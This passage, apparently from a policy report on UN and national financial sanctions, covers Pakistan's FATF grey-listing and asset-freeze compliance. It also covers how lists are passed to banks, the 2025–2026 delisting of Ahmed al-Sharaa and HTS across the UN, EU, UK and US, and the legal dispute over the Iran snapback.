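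|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant, out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 31 | 38 |
| Recommendation 6 | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Effectiveness against terrorist funds (Outcome 10) | Low | No new grade | No new grade | No new grade reported |

The only improvement in February 2020 concerned the financial intelligence unit, according to FATF's *Pakistan's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2020). The last column comes from FATF's 2022 publication of the same title.

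The bottom row is empty because these follow-up reports deal with laws and rules. APG's *1st Follow-Up Report* (2020) left effectiveness to a later assessment, and the second follow-up omitted it too. APG's 2021 analysis of Recommendation 6 therefore covers how fast the ministry issues orders and whom they bind, but not how many accounts were frozen.

The FATF looked at practice separately, through the action plans. In June 2022 it kept Pakistan on the grey list but said it might remove the country after a visit to verify progress, according to Geo News' *Timeline — How Pakistan's journey with FATF unfolded*. The visit took place before the FATF's October meeting, where it removed Pakistan and Nicaragua from the list (FATF, 2022). The Diplomat's *Pakistan Comes Off the FATF Grey List. Can It Stay the Course?* (2022) quoted the FATF's president, T. Raja Kumar, as saying that Pakistan had significantly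 improved the effectiveness of its system. Pakistan still had to report to the APG on its progress.

### Unable or unwilling

The Soufan Center attributes uneven use of the sanctions to two causes, a lack of capacity and a lack of political will. Training and money can help with a lack of capacity, while a lack of will calls for pressure. Outsiders struggle to tell the two apart, because a government that does not want to act can claim to be short of staff. One rough test is how a gap eventually closed. If it took only an official's signature, under powers the state already had, lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the delay.

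By this test, Pakistan could have fixed its orders much earlier. The foreign ministry dealt with the undefined "all concerned" in March 2019 under the Act of 1948, nine months after the grey-listing. The ministry had been issuing orders late, but it soon began issuing them even on public holidays. Pakistan also had a tool that many states lack, a national identity database with photographs and fingerprints that subscribing banks can search. Its national terrorist list includes identity card numbers, so banks checking it do not have to rely on the spelling of a name.

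Other gaps took more work to close. The government had to arrange to move the post office's accounts elsewhere, set up supervisory boards for the savings directorate and for accountants, and create a directorate to supervise jewellers and estate agents. The foreign secretary wrote in the 2019 guidelines that provincial governments in particular had needed a fuller explanation of the law. These gaps look more like a lack of capacity, though the government might have started sooner.

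The strongest evidence that Pakistan was unwilling to act is its record on prosecutions. In March 2022, nearly four years into the process, the FATF was still urging Pakistan to show that it was investigating and prosecuting senior leaders and commanders of UN-listed groups. Pakistan had courts, police and a powerful army, and it had already rewritten dozens of rules in two years.

Pakistan's government gave a different account. In the guidelines, Foreign Minister Shah Mahmood Qureshi called the country a major victim of terrorism that had suffered huge human and economic losses. When the grey-listing took effect in 2018, officials rejected the charge of lax financial supervision as unjustified, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan formally placed on FATF grey list*. They said they had already asked banks to drop their "good guy" lists. In screening, the term usually means lists of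 customers whom a bank has cleared and for whom the software suppresses later alerts. When the critical evaluation came out, Pakistan's Press Information Department (2019) objected that it covered events only up to October 2018 and so missed later progress on UN freezes. The objection was fair for the order of March 2019, although the first follow-up report, four months later, left the grade on Recommendation 6 unchanged.

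India, the most prominent critic, saw the grey-listing as confirming that Pakistan was not sincere about acting against terrorist groups on its soil, according to The Wire's *FATF arm finds critical gaps Pakistan's actions against terror groups*. Prime Minister Imran Khan told the UN General Assembly in September 2019 that India was trying to get Pakistan blacklisted in order to bankrupt it. His suspicion was understandable, since India is a member of the FATF and Pakistan is not. But anyone who read Pakistan's orders could see the faults in them, and Pakistan later corrected most of those faults. The experts who reviewed the corrections for APG came from Canada, China, France, the Maldives, New Zealand and Spain, a group that neither India nor Pakistan's allies controlled.

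### How common weak implementation is

The FATF and its partner bodies have begun a new round of mutual evaluations. By 26 May 2026 FATF (2026) had published grades from this round for seven countries:

| Country | Recommendation 6 | Outcome 10 (terrorist funds) | Outcome 11 (weapons of mass destruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Largely compliant | Moderate | Moderate |
| Belgium | Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate |
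| Italy | Largely compliant | Moderate | Substantial |
| Latvia | Largely compliant | Substantial | High |
| Malaysia | Compliant | Substantial | Substantial |
| Serbia | Largely compliant | Moderate | Substantial |
| Singapore | Largely compliant | Moderate | Moderate |

Six of the seven have laws that fully or nearly meet Recommendation 6. Only Latvia and Malaysia are rated above moderate at keeping funds from terrorists, and the FATF defines moderate as needing major improvements. The other five include Singapore, one of the world's main financial centres. As with Belgium, though, the rating covers more than asset freezes.

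Five of these countries are in Europe, two are in South-East Asia and none is poor, so the table cannot be used to compare regions or income groups. Pakistan's low grades come from the previous round, which used an older version of the FATF's method.

All eight countries on the grey list of June 2018, which also dates from the previous round, had been given tasks on asset freezes. Ethiopia, Pakistan, Serbia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Tunisia still had work to do on terrorism-related freezes or on sanctions law in general. Sri Lanka's remaining task concerned the sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Syria and Yemen had adopted freezing procedures by 2014, but the FATF could not safely visit to check whether anyone used them. Countries join the grey list because their systems are weak, so these eight are weak evidence about the average state. They do suggest that where controls on illicit finance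 are poor, asset freezes are usually among the problems.

The UN's own evidence is more limited. For a joint report in 2020, the Monitoring Team and another UN counter-terrorism body sent states a questionnaire, and 112 of the 193 members replied. Almost 90% of those said they announced list changes to firms on an official website, a great improvement on the manual systems many had used before. But most said they had not named anyone or frozen anyone's assets under resolution 1373, according to The Soufan Center. Replying was voluntary, and the 81 states that did not reply may well have weaker systems.

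A state may have frozen nothing because its banks hold no terrorist money. The answers also concern national lists, so they do not show how many states have frozen assets under the 1267 list. The Monitoring Team inferred that the total amount frozen under that list was fairly small, because the 1267 committee received only about four requests a year from 2011 to 2021 for exemptions to cover expenses such as food and rent.

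Four requests a year is few for a list of more than 200 people, but some of those people are in hiding or have never had a bank account, and others may live in states that do not pass on requests. Banks may therefore be missing accounts, or there may be few accounts to find. The Council cannot easily tell which is true, because member states do not have to report to the UN how they apply the freeze.

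### What a state needs

A state needs a legal basis, a staffed office, supervisors, suitable software and a way to reach small firms. The *Guidance Document on the Implementation of Targeted Financial Sanctions and Sanctions Evasion* (2025) from MENAFATF, the FATF's partner body for the Middle East and North Africa, shows how governments in the region try to provide them. The governments supplied the examples themselves, so the examples describe how each system should work and do not prove that it does.

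Iraq has the simplest legal basis of the states described here. UN decisions take effect there as soon as the Security Council publishes them, and notices to firms follow. A law can exist for years without anyone knowing whether it works, as in Syria. Syria's committee for freezing terrorist funds operates under a 2014 cabinet resolution, and in the same year the FATF accepted that the country had largely completed its plan on paper.

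The office has to notice each change and bring in the other agencies that hold useful records. Jordan's committee has thirteen members, including the central bank, the intelligence service, the land department and the register of associations. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a team on duty day and night. A small country can hardly spare that many people for a list that may change only a few times a season. But if it relies on one official, and that person is on leave when a name is published, the freeze can be delayed by a week.

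Software can do part of this work:

| Government | How it passes on a UN change |
|---|---|
| Jordan | A system checks the UN website every hour and sends an alert to a phone app |
| UAE | A system checks the UN's press releases every two hours, and the team on duty forwards any change |
| Palestine | A committee must circulate the change within 16 hours of publication |
| Iraq | Firms get an electronic notice at once and a written one as well |

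Which page the software checks matters as much as how often it checks. A system that monitored only press releases, however often, would have detected the removals of 24 October 2026 two days late, so the XML file is the better source.

Small firms are harder to reach. Jordan lets anyone in the country install its app, which helps a money-changer with one shop and no compliance department. The owner learns from the app that a name is new, but still has to compare it with a customer's identity card and know what to do if they match. MENAFATF reports that some firms do not understand their duties and need training and written guides. Unlicensed money-transfer dealers are outside the system, because a government cannot train or inspect businesses it has not found.

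Supervisors must then find out whether licensed firms acted on the notice. In Pakistan, the bodies that were to supervise accountants, jewellers and estate agents had only begun their work, with questionnaires and risk assessments, when APG reviewed them in 2020. APG had no information about any supervision of lawyers.

MENAFATF names outdated systems and the high cost of new technology such as artificial intelligence among the obstacles. That cost is real for a bank that screens millions of payments, but it is a weaker excuse for a government, because the UN's file is free and a short program can check it every hour. The larger and more lasting expense is the staff who answer firms' questions at night and inspect shops in distant towns.

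### Whether grey-listing works

The Soufan Center considers the threat of grey-listing more successful than any duty in the UN's counter-terrorism resolutions. The United States and others first tried to have states with poor records named publicly at the UN. They turned to the FATF because the 1267 committee decides by consensus and the Monitoring Team was reluctant to single out governments whose help it might need. No single FATF member has a veto, according to the Soufan Center.

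Pakistan's laws support this view. Its grade on Recommendation 6 rose within nineteen months of the 2019 evaluation, whereas Belgium, which was not on the grey list, had the same middling grade in 2015 and 2025. The 1267 resolutions had bound Pakistan for almost twenty years before it defined who had to obey its freezing orders, which it did within a year of being put on the grey list. The evaluation itself and Pakistan's need for foreign loans may also have pushed the government to act.

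The effect on practice is less certain. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Country briefing* (2022) gives low effectiveness as one of the main reasons for Pakistan's listing. The FATF's visit is evidence that practice had improved by 2022, and *Pakistan Exits FATF Grey List* (2022), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the FATF agreed by consensus that both plans were complete. But completing a plan is easier than earning a new effectiveness grade, because the country knows the tasks in advance and can concentrate on them. Serbia's experience suggests that practice changes more slowly than law. Its 2018 grey-list plan required it to show that it froze terrorist assets without delay. By December 2025 its laws were largely compliant, but its effectiveness against terrorist funds was still only moderate.

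Grey-listing also has costs, many of which fall on people with no say in sanctions policy. The Basel Institute called removal from the list essential for Pakistan to regain access to foreign aid and investment, and The Diplomat expected it to make borrowing easier. Neither put a figure on the loss. Any estimate would have to separate the effect of the grey list from the effects of Pakistan's debts and political crises in the same years.

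Much of the damage can come through correspondent accounts, which a local bank holds at a foreign bank to make payments abroad. A Pakistani importer who owes dollars to a German supplier usually needs a chain of such accounts. When foreign banks close these accounts, small local banks are the easiest to drop. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign bank must spend an extra $100,000 a year on checks for each client bank in a grey-listed country. For a large client that sends 500,000 payments a year, this adds 20 cents to each. For a small one that sends 5,000, it adds $20, a tenth of a $200 payment. Many of the costs of checking a client bank do not depend on its size, so closing a small bank's account will often be cheaper than keeping it.

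The FATF knows that stricter checks can stop legitimate payments. When it removed Pakistan from its grey list, it also moved Myanmar to its more severe list, commonly called the black list, and asked countries to ensure that the extra checks did not disrupt aid, charity work or remittances. That request does not change the foreign bank's costs. If a small bank loses its correspondent account, its customers may turn to hawala dealers, who move money through informal networks and may not check any list. Pakistan's own risk assessment put hawala in the highest risk category. The pressure that improves screening at large banks can therefore also move some payments to dealers who may not screen them.

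## Ahmed al-Sharaa's delisting and the differences between the UN, EU, UK and US lists

On 6 November 2025 the Security Council removed Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and its interior minister, Anas Khattab, from the 1267 list. Al-Sharaa had led the Al-Nusrah Front, which began as Al-Qaida's branch in Syria and later became Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS). In late 2024 HTS led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad (Security Council Report, *Counter-Terrorism*, 2025), and in January 2025 al-Sharaa became interim president. He stayed on the list for the next nine months, so every UN member state had a duty to freeze his assets while he was head of state.

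The Council delisted al-Sharaa through resolution 2799, which the United States sponsored. Fourteen members voted for it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2799 (2025)* (2025). China's representative warned that foreign fighters, including members of the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, still threatened Syria's security. He also accused the sponsor of pushing the text forward to serve its own interests.

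HTS stayed on the list for almost four more months, until the 1267 committee removed it by consensus on 27 February 2026. The United States had circulated a draft in June 2025 covering both the two men and the group, but the negotiations separated the group's delisting from the men's, according to Abdulghany (2026), in *Delisting “Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham” and “al-Nusra” from UN Sanctions*. China also wanted a time limit on the men's removal and a later Council review, but got neither.

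A resolution needs the agreement of fewer members than a committee decision, because the committee normally decides by consensus, although Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, describes the resolution as the higher procedural threshold. China could have blocked the two men's removal by either route, but a public vote let it record its objections while allowing the removal.

The case for removing HTS was that it had broken with Al-Qaida after 2016, and UN monitors had seen no "active links" between the two by mid-2025. Abdulghany is uneasy about the speed of the process, which took about fourteen months from Assad's fall, and expects other armed groups that come to power to cite it as a precedent. The Taliban have ruled Afghanistan since 2021 and are still under UN sanctions.

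### When each authority acted

Removal from the UN list did not by itself take anyone off the EU or US list, and some governments had begun to lift their own sanctions months earlier.

| Authority | Al-Sharaa | HTS |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Removed 6 November 2025 | Removed 27 February 2026 |
| EU | Removal took effect 14 November 2025 | Removal took effect 11 March 2026 |
| UK | Freeze ended automatically 6 November 2025; removed from the published list the next day | Order to lift the terrorism ban 21 October 2025; freeze ended automatically 27 February 2026; removed from the published list 2 March |
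| US | Licence to deal with him 23 May 2025; removed from the SDN List 7 November 2025 | Removed from one terrorist list 8 July 2025; removed from the SDN List 24 August 2026 |

Khattab's dates are the same as al-Sharaa's. By late 2026 neither man was on any of the four lists, and nor was HTS.

The United States moved first, with OFAC's *General License No. 25*, which allowed Americans to deal with the new Syrian government and with a list of sanctioned people and companies, including al-Sharaa and Khattab. It did not release anything that American banks had already frozen. In July the State Department revoked HTS's status as a Foreign Terrorist Organization, a label that makes it a crime to give a group material support, according to OFAC's *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2025). A second American designation, under the 2001 executive order on terrorism, kept HTS on the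 SDN List for another thirteen months. OFAC's *Removal of Syria's designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* announced the end of that designation and of General License No. 25, which OFAC no longer considered necessary.

Britain also had two measures against HTS, a ban and an asset freeze. It had banned the group in 2017 as an alias of Al-Qaida, which made membership a crime. The UK government's *UK removes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list* explains the decision to lift the ban as a way to work more closely with Damascus on counter-terrorism and chemical weapons. The asset freeze was separate, because British law ties it to the UN's list. Canada dropped HTS from its own terrorist list in December 2025, but the group was still under UN sanctions there, as Global Sanctions' *Canada removes Hay’at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist entities list* (2025) points out. Both governments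 had to wait for the Council before they could unfreeze the group's money.

The EU's extra legal step delayed both removals. An EU spokesperson promised on 7 November that the EU would follow the UN, according to Arab News' *Britain removes sanctions on Syria's president, EU to follow* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2327* (2025) appeared six days later and took effect on 14 November. EU banks therefore still had to freeze al-Sharaa's assets when he visited the White House on 10 November. Removing HTS took twelve days, and the European Commission (2026) adopted the regulation to do so on 9 March and published it the next day.

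Some people connected with HTS remained under US sanctions after OFAC delisted the group. On the same day, OFAC took more than 100 other people and entities off the SDN List, according to Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026), but it redesignated two former HTS affiliates on new grounds. Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) explains that one man had supported Al-Qaida and the other had acted for Hurras al-Din, another Syrian group. A bank that unfroze every account linked to HTS would have released these two men's accounts too.

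### One man under several names

Until October 2025 the UN's entry for Ahmed al-Sharaa did not contain that surname. The committee had listed him in July 2013 under his nom de guerre, Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani, and included other spellings of it as aliases. The entry gave his birth as between 1976 and 1980 and had no passport number. A bank that checked the president's legal name against the UN's file would probably not have got an alert, however good its software, because the two names have almost nothing in common.

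On 16 October 2025 the UN Security Council made Ahmad Hussain al-Sharaa the main name in his sanctions entry, corrected his date of birth to 29 October 1982 and added the number of a Syrian passport issued that February. It removed him from its list three weeks later. The UK government (2025) copied the correction on 17 October, but the European Commission (2025) didn't adopt it until 29 October, so the EU's list had his legal name for only about two weeks.

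The EU's version also mixed up two sets of details. The UN listed Amjad al-Naimi as one of his aliases and attached a birth year of 1980, a mother's name and an address in Mosul to that alias alone. The European Commission's entry listed these as al-Sharaa's own second birth year, second mother's name and second address. A customer with a similar name who was born in 1980 would have been harder to rule out under the EU's entry than under the UN's.

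In its licence of May 2025, OFAC referred to "Syrian President Ahmed al-Sharaa" in a note and to "AL-JAWLANI, Abu Muhammad" in the annex, without saying that they were the same man. Reference numbers would avoid this problem if everyone used the same ones. The UN's number for him was QDi.317, but Britain then kept two official lists and gave him a different number on each, AQD0115 and 12883. The FCDO's removal notice of November 2025, as Guernsey's regulator passed it on, listed all three numbers, so a bank could find the right record without relying on the spelling of his name.

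HTS had the reverse problem, because the United Nations (2026) announced its removal under the older name, Al-Nusrah Front for the People of the Levant, and gave HTS as an alias.

### Why the lists are of such different sizes

Most national sanctions lists contain the UN's names and add others. OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions*, which draws on 94 sources, gives these figures for 30 November 2026:

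| List | Records | Compared with the UN |
|---|---|---|
| UN Consolidated List | 1,402 | 1 |
| UK Sanctions List | 7,163 | 5 times |
| EU financial sanctions | 8,348 | 6 times |
| US SDN List | 38,569 | 28 times |

These are database records, not sanctioned people, so the ratios are rough. The UN's own file had 877 names in March 2025, and 121 Iranian names returned to it that September. That makes about 1,000, close to the 1,004 in Sanctions Checklist's *UN Security Council Consolidated Sanctions List*. OpenSanctions' *UK FCDO Sanctions List* counted 6,450 sanctioned targets among 7,153 searchable records in June 2026.

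The American list also changes much faster. The 1267 committee rarely adds anyone, while OFAC added 154 people and entities in November 2025, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2025). *White House Terminates Most Syria Sanctions* (2025) reports that when the United States ended its general sanctions on Syria in mid-2025, OFAC took 518 names off the SDN List and designated 139 people and entities tied to the Assad government under a different order.

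Much of the difference in size comes from what each authority may punish. Each UN committee is limited to particular groups, conflicts or weapons programmes, while a national government can create a new ground for sanctions whenever it likes. The US has one that neither the UN nor the EU has, which covers International Criminal Court cases against officials of countries that do not accept the court's jurisdiction. The State Department used it on 18 August 2026 to designate the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

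The required evidence also varies. For its own designations, Britain needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is involved in the conduct it is targeting, and OFAC needs reason to believe it. The EU's own terrorist list relies on decisions by national authorities. All of these standards are well below that for a criminal conviction, but the same intelligence could satisfy one government and not another.

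Identical lists could still freeze different companies because ownership rules differ. OFAC treats a company as blocked if listed people together own 50% or more of it, even if the company itself is not listed. *Sanctions Compliance*, a guide from a screening company, explains that the EU and Britain also look at ownership and control, but their tests are not the same. Suppose one listed man owns 30% of a trading firm and another, unconnected with him, owns 20%. OFAC would add their shares together and treat the firm as blocked. In Britain the threshold is more than 50%, and officials do not normally combine unconnected owners' shares, so the firm could probably keep its account unless one of the men controlled it in some other way.

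### How far the lists overlap

Few figures exist on how much sanctions lists overlap. In the data that Smith and colleagues used to test name matching, the average record appeared in 1.32 of 293 sources, and most records appeared in only one. But those sources include company registers and lists of politicians, so the average is weak evidence about the four main sanctions lists.

OpenSanctions' *How we deduplicate companies and people across data sources* (2021) reports that twelve sources named Han Se Pak, the head of a North Korean arms company, but only five named Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Russian military group Wagner. The likely reason is that the Security Council has sanctioned North Korea's arms trade, and every state has to apply those sanctions, whereas Russia could have vetoed any UN measure against Prigozhin.

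Nobody appears to have published a count of the people on the UN's list who are missing from OFAC's SDN List. OpenSanctions has the data to produce one, because it merges records of the same person and tracks the source of each. A researcher could count the merged records that have the UN but not OFAC as a source, though anyone whose records were not merged because their name was spelled differently would be wrongly counted as missing.

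For the 1267 list the number is probably small. The United States can stop any listing it disagrees with, and it often acts first, as it did with Nabagala. Two Haitians on whom the US imposed counter-terrorism sanctions in late 2025 were later added to a UN list, according to Alaco, a London consultancy. Gaps are more likely when OFAC removes someone first. In August 2026 it removed HTS and more than 100 others, while the UN committee kept three men tied to HTS on its list until October. If any of the three were among those OFAC removed, American banks could serve them for two months while British banks could not.

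### What a bank with several branches does

Each branch has to obey the law of the country it is in. Suppose a bank has branches in New York, London and Paris, and a customer at each one asks to send money to al-Sharaa or HTS. The answers depend on the date:

| Payment | New York | London | Paris | Whole bank, under the strictest list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To al-Sharaa, 1 July 2025 | Allowed under the licence | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
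| To al-Sharaa, 10 November 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Refuse | Refuse |
| To HTS, 1 June 2026 | Refuse, unless the licence covers it | Allowed | Allowed | Refuse |

A bank could program these answers into its software and update them whenever the law changes. Many banks find it simpler to screen every customer and payment against all the lists and refuse anyone on any of them. Even Starling, which has no branches, had a policy of checking all four. Screening suppliers sell the lists together. Maxsight's *Sanctions lists covered by Sanctions360* describes a product that checks names against several governments' lists and also calculates which companies fall under OFAC's 50% rule.

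If a bank's branches followed different rules, a customer whom the Paris branch has to refuse could open an account in London and send the money on from there. With a single rule, staff also have less to learn, and the bank doesn't have to work out which law governs a payment that involves three countries.

The strictest-list rule harms people whom some authorities have cleared or never listed. Under this rule, a person's freeze starts when the first authority lists them and ends when the last one removes them. Nabagala would have lost her account in July 2024 instead of March 2026. HTS would have stayed blocked until August 2026, 178 days after the UN removed it. A bank in The Hague, where the International Criminal Court sits, would have to turn away the court's president even though no Dutch or EU sanction requires it.

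Banks also have less reason to hurry with removals than with additions, because acting late on an addition may break the law, while acting late on a removal usually leads to nothing worse than a complaint, unless the customer sues. After the US changes of August 2026, Baker McKenzie advised firms that had relied on the Syria licence to update their internal policies and screening records. Until a bank does that, its systems can keep blocking a customer even after every official block has ended.

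### How OFAC's list reaches banks outside the United States

OFAC's rules bind American banks and their foreign branches. A bank in Amman or Istanbul is not normally subject to American law, but it usually has to take the SDN List into account because it needs dollars.

Most international dollar payments pass through a correspondent account at a bank in the United States. Suppose a man comes off the UN's list and Jordan's but is still on OFAC's. His bank in Amman may lawfully give him an account in dinars. If he sends $5,000 to a supplier in Turkey, the payment will probably go through New York, where the American bank must freeze the money until OFAC permits its release. After one or two such payments, the bank in Amman may decide that he isn't worth keeping as a customer.

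A 2019 amendment to the executive order on terrorism also allows the Treasury to restrict or close a foreign bank's American correspondent accounts if the bank knowingly handles a significant transaction for someone designated under the order. This applies even if the payment is in euros and never passes through the United States. Lawyers call such measures secondary sanctions because they target people who deal with the sanctioned person. OFAC puts a warning on the entries concerned. The OFAC (2025) notice of Khattab's removal shows that his entry had carried one, and CUS's *US Treasury Report* (2026), a circular posted in Cyprus, reproduces a similar one for an Iranian in Dubai whom OFAC added to its list in August 2026.

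The bank's choice is easy because an ordinary customer might bring in $50 a year in fees, while losing its New York account could end the bank's dollar business. The law requires only that a transaction be "significant" before the Treasury can act, and few banks would want to risk a transaction that might qualify.

A UN delisting may therefore change little for the person concerned if OFAC keeps them on its list. HTS is a partial example. Between February and August 2026, the UN, the EU and Britain no longer listed it, but it was still on OFAC's SDN List, and the American licence covered only its role in the Syrian government. A foreign bank would have had to decide whether the licence covered a given payment. Rubio (2026), in *Rescission of Syria’s Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, presented the American changes of 24 August as removing the last major barriers to private investment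 in Syria, six months after the UN had lifted its measures.

In al-Sharaa's case, however, the United States acted first. OFAC had licensed dollar dealings with him in May 2025, so the Council's decision in November mattered more for travel and for banks in Europe than for dollar payments. In both cases the American decision determined when dollar payments became possible.

### Whether separate lists strengthen or weaken the UN's

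Supporters of national lists argue that these lists fill gaps left by a divided Council. A single member can stop a listing in the 1267 committee, and a permanent member can block any UN sanctions on itself or its allies. The governor whose account Bank of Scotland failed to block was under British sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea, which the UN could never have imposed because Russia has a veto. National lists are also quicker, and they can prepare the way for a UN listing, as happened with Nabagala and the two Haitians. The Charter does not stop a state from freezing more assets than the Council requires.

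The opposite view is that the UN's list loses authority when banks and governments treat another list as decisive. Washington announced its Syria policy in May 2025, licensed dealings with a UN-listed president ten days later, and then brought the Council a draft that would make such dealings lawful for everyone else. This was part of the reason China complained about the sponsor's own interests. A government also has reason to doubt that the committee's decisions matter if its citizen comes off the UN's list and still cannot find a bank. And as the American list grows, it increasingly serves purposes that other states reject, such as sanctioning the International Criminal Court, though those states' banks may still feel they have to follow it.

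Both arguments are sound, but they concern different acts. A state that adds names to its own list still meets the UN's minimum. A state does more serious damage when it falls below that minimum, as the US appears to have done with General License 25, which for more than five months allowed Americans to make funds available to al-Sharaa while the UN still listed him. Britain and Canada also wanted better relations with Damascus, and both ended their own terrorism bans on HTS before the Council acted. But they kept its assets frozen until February 2026, because their laws gave them no way to release the money while the UN still listed the group.

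## Iran since September 2025 and the dispute over whether a UN list is in force

Since 28 September 2025 the UN Consolidated List has again included 121 people and organisations connected with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Most members of the Security Council say that every state must freeze the assets of those listed, but China and Russia say that these sanctions no longer exist. By contrast, governments differed over how to treat Ahmed al-Sharaa but agreed that he was on the list until 6 November 2025 and off it afterwards.

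### How snapback works

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. One of them, resolution 1737 of December 2006, created a committee to run the sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the EU. Iran accepted limits on the programme and outside monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 of July 2015 and lifted the earlier sanctions.

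Once the UN sanctions on Iran were lifted, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them if Iran broke the deal. The negotiators therefore included a clause known as snapback. When a party to the deal notifies the Council that another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments, a 30-day period begins. The old sanctions return at the end of that period unless the Council has adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. France, the UK or the US can veto that resolution, so a veto can bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them.

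France, Germany and the UK gave notice on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the draft resolution on 8 September, according to Security Council Report (2025). On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

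Russia and China then proposed extending the deal's ten-year term by six months, to April 2026, to give diplomats more time. France replied that Iran had refused even minimal steps, such as renewing co-operation with nuclear inspectors and disclosing where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The proposal failed on 26 September by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

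The UN Secretariat says the sanctions returned at 8 pm New York time on Saturday 27 September. Some governments give the date as the 28th because it was already Sunday in Europe and Asia. The restored measures include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, travel bans and asset freezes (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

### What each side argues

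The three European states rely on the procedure in resolution 2231. They say that Iran had failed to keep important commitments, that they gave notice as paragraphs 11 and 12 require, and that the Council did not vote to continue sanctions relief. They conclude that the six old resolutions came back into force and that the Charter obliges every state to apply them. They also say that only the paragraphs of resolution 2231 that had lifted the sanctions have expired. At a Council meeting in March 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), France added that the UN Secretariat and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, both treat the old resolutions as restored.

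Russia argued at the same meeting that the European notice was void. It said the three states had never given Iran the promised economic benefits and had breached the deal by keeping their own sanctions after October 2023. Russia argued that a party that breaks an agreement cannot use the remedies in it, a principle lawyers call "clean hands". It also said the three had skipped the dispute procedure in Vienna, which paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal require before a complaint reaches the Council. The Europeans say they used this procedure in 2020, but Russia says procedural gaps prevented it from ever starting.

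If the notice was void, the votes in September changed nothing, and resolution 2231 ran until its planned end on 18 October 2025, when the Council was due to stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

China also calls the snapback legally and procedurally flawed, and says the Council never reached a consensus on it. Iran puts more weight on how the other parties behaved. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal and the Europeans by failing to keep their promises. In December its ambassador said that resolution 2231 had "ceased to have any legal effect or operative mandate", as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

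The disagreement is about whether the notice of 28 August triggered snapback, because the Council's work on Iran was to end in October unless someone had triggered it first. The Europeans seem to have the better case. Paragraph 11 requires a party only to notify the Council of what it believes to be a significant failure, and nobody else has to agree. That also answers China's point about consensus, since the clause was meant to work without it. The clean-hands argument would make snapback almost unusable, because by the time a deal breaks down each side can usually accuse the other of a breach.

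Russia's point about the dispute procedure is more serious, since the text of the deal is an annex to the resolution. Failing to follow the procedure would invalidate the notice only if the procedure is a condition for a valid notice, rather than just a duty that the parties owe one another. The body of the resolution encourages the parties to settle disputes this way, which is weaker than a condition, so the Europeans are probably right on this point too.

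An earlier attempt shows that claiming to have triggered snapback is not enough to put names back on the UN's list. In August 2020 the first Trump administration demanded that the sanctions return, two years after it withdrew the United States from the deal. Britain, France and Germany rejected the demand. The Council's president, then Indonesia, said it was "not in a position to take further action" because members disagreed, according to DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020). The old names stayed off the list. Members also disagreed in 2025, but the president put a draft to a vote and the Secretariat acted on the result.

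### How 121 names came back

On Sunday 28 September the Secretariat confirmed that the names were back on the Consolidated List, according to SunStar's *Iran sanctions reactivated* (2025). They were the 43 individuals and 78 entities that the UN had listed before resolution 2231. Russia calls the relisting illegal and says it broke Article 100 of the Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. But screening software uses the UN's file, which has no field to mark an entry as disputed. For many banks, the Secretariat's decision therefore determined in practice whether an Iranian name would raise an alert.

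| Date in 2025 | Authority | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | UN Secretariat | Republished the 121 names |
| By 29 September | EU | Restored its sanctions |
| 29 September | UK | Added 71 names of its own |
| 1 October | UK | Reapplied the 121 UN names |
| 1 October | Guernsey and the British Virgin Islands | Passed on the British notice of the UN names |
| 3 October | Turks and Caicos Islands | Passed on the notice of the 71 British names |

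Reuters' *UK publishes new sanctions over Iran nuclear programme* (2025) reports that the British measures of 29 September followed similar ones by the UN and the EU. The EU thus took at most two days to follow the UN, compared with nine in the case of Hamidah Nabagala. The 30-day period probably helped, because officials could prepare the legal texts in advance.

The same period gave the people on the old list a month's public warning, which defeats much of the purpose of an asset freeze. This did less damage in Britain, where 78 of the 121 entries were already on the British list, according to the BVI Financial Services Commission's *Sanctions Circular No 91* (2025). The other 43 had until the weekend of 27 September, and perhaps until 1 October, to move any money they held in London. The rule that makes the 1267 list binding in Britain from day to day does not cover them, because the Iranian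 names come under separate regulations.

Some of the 71 names Britain added were large financial and energy companies with ordinary business under way. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, therefore issued a licence on 29 September that let firms wind down transactions involving certain Iranian banks, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

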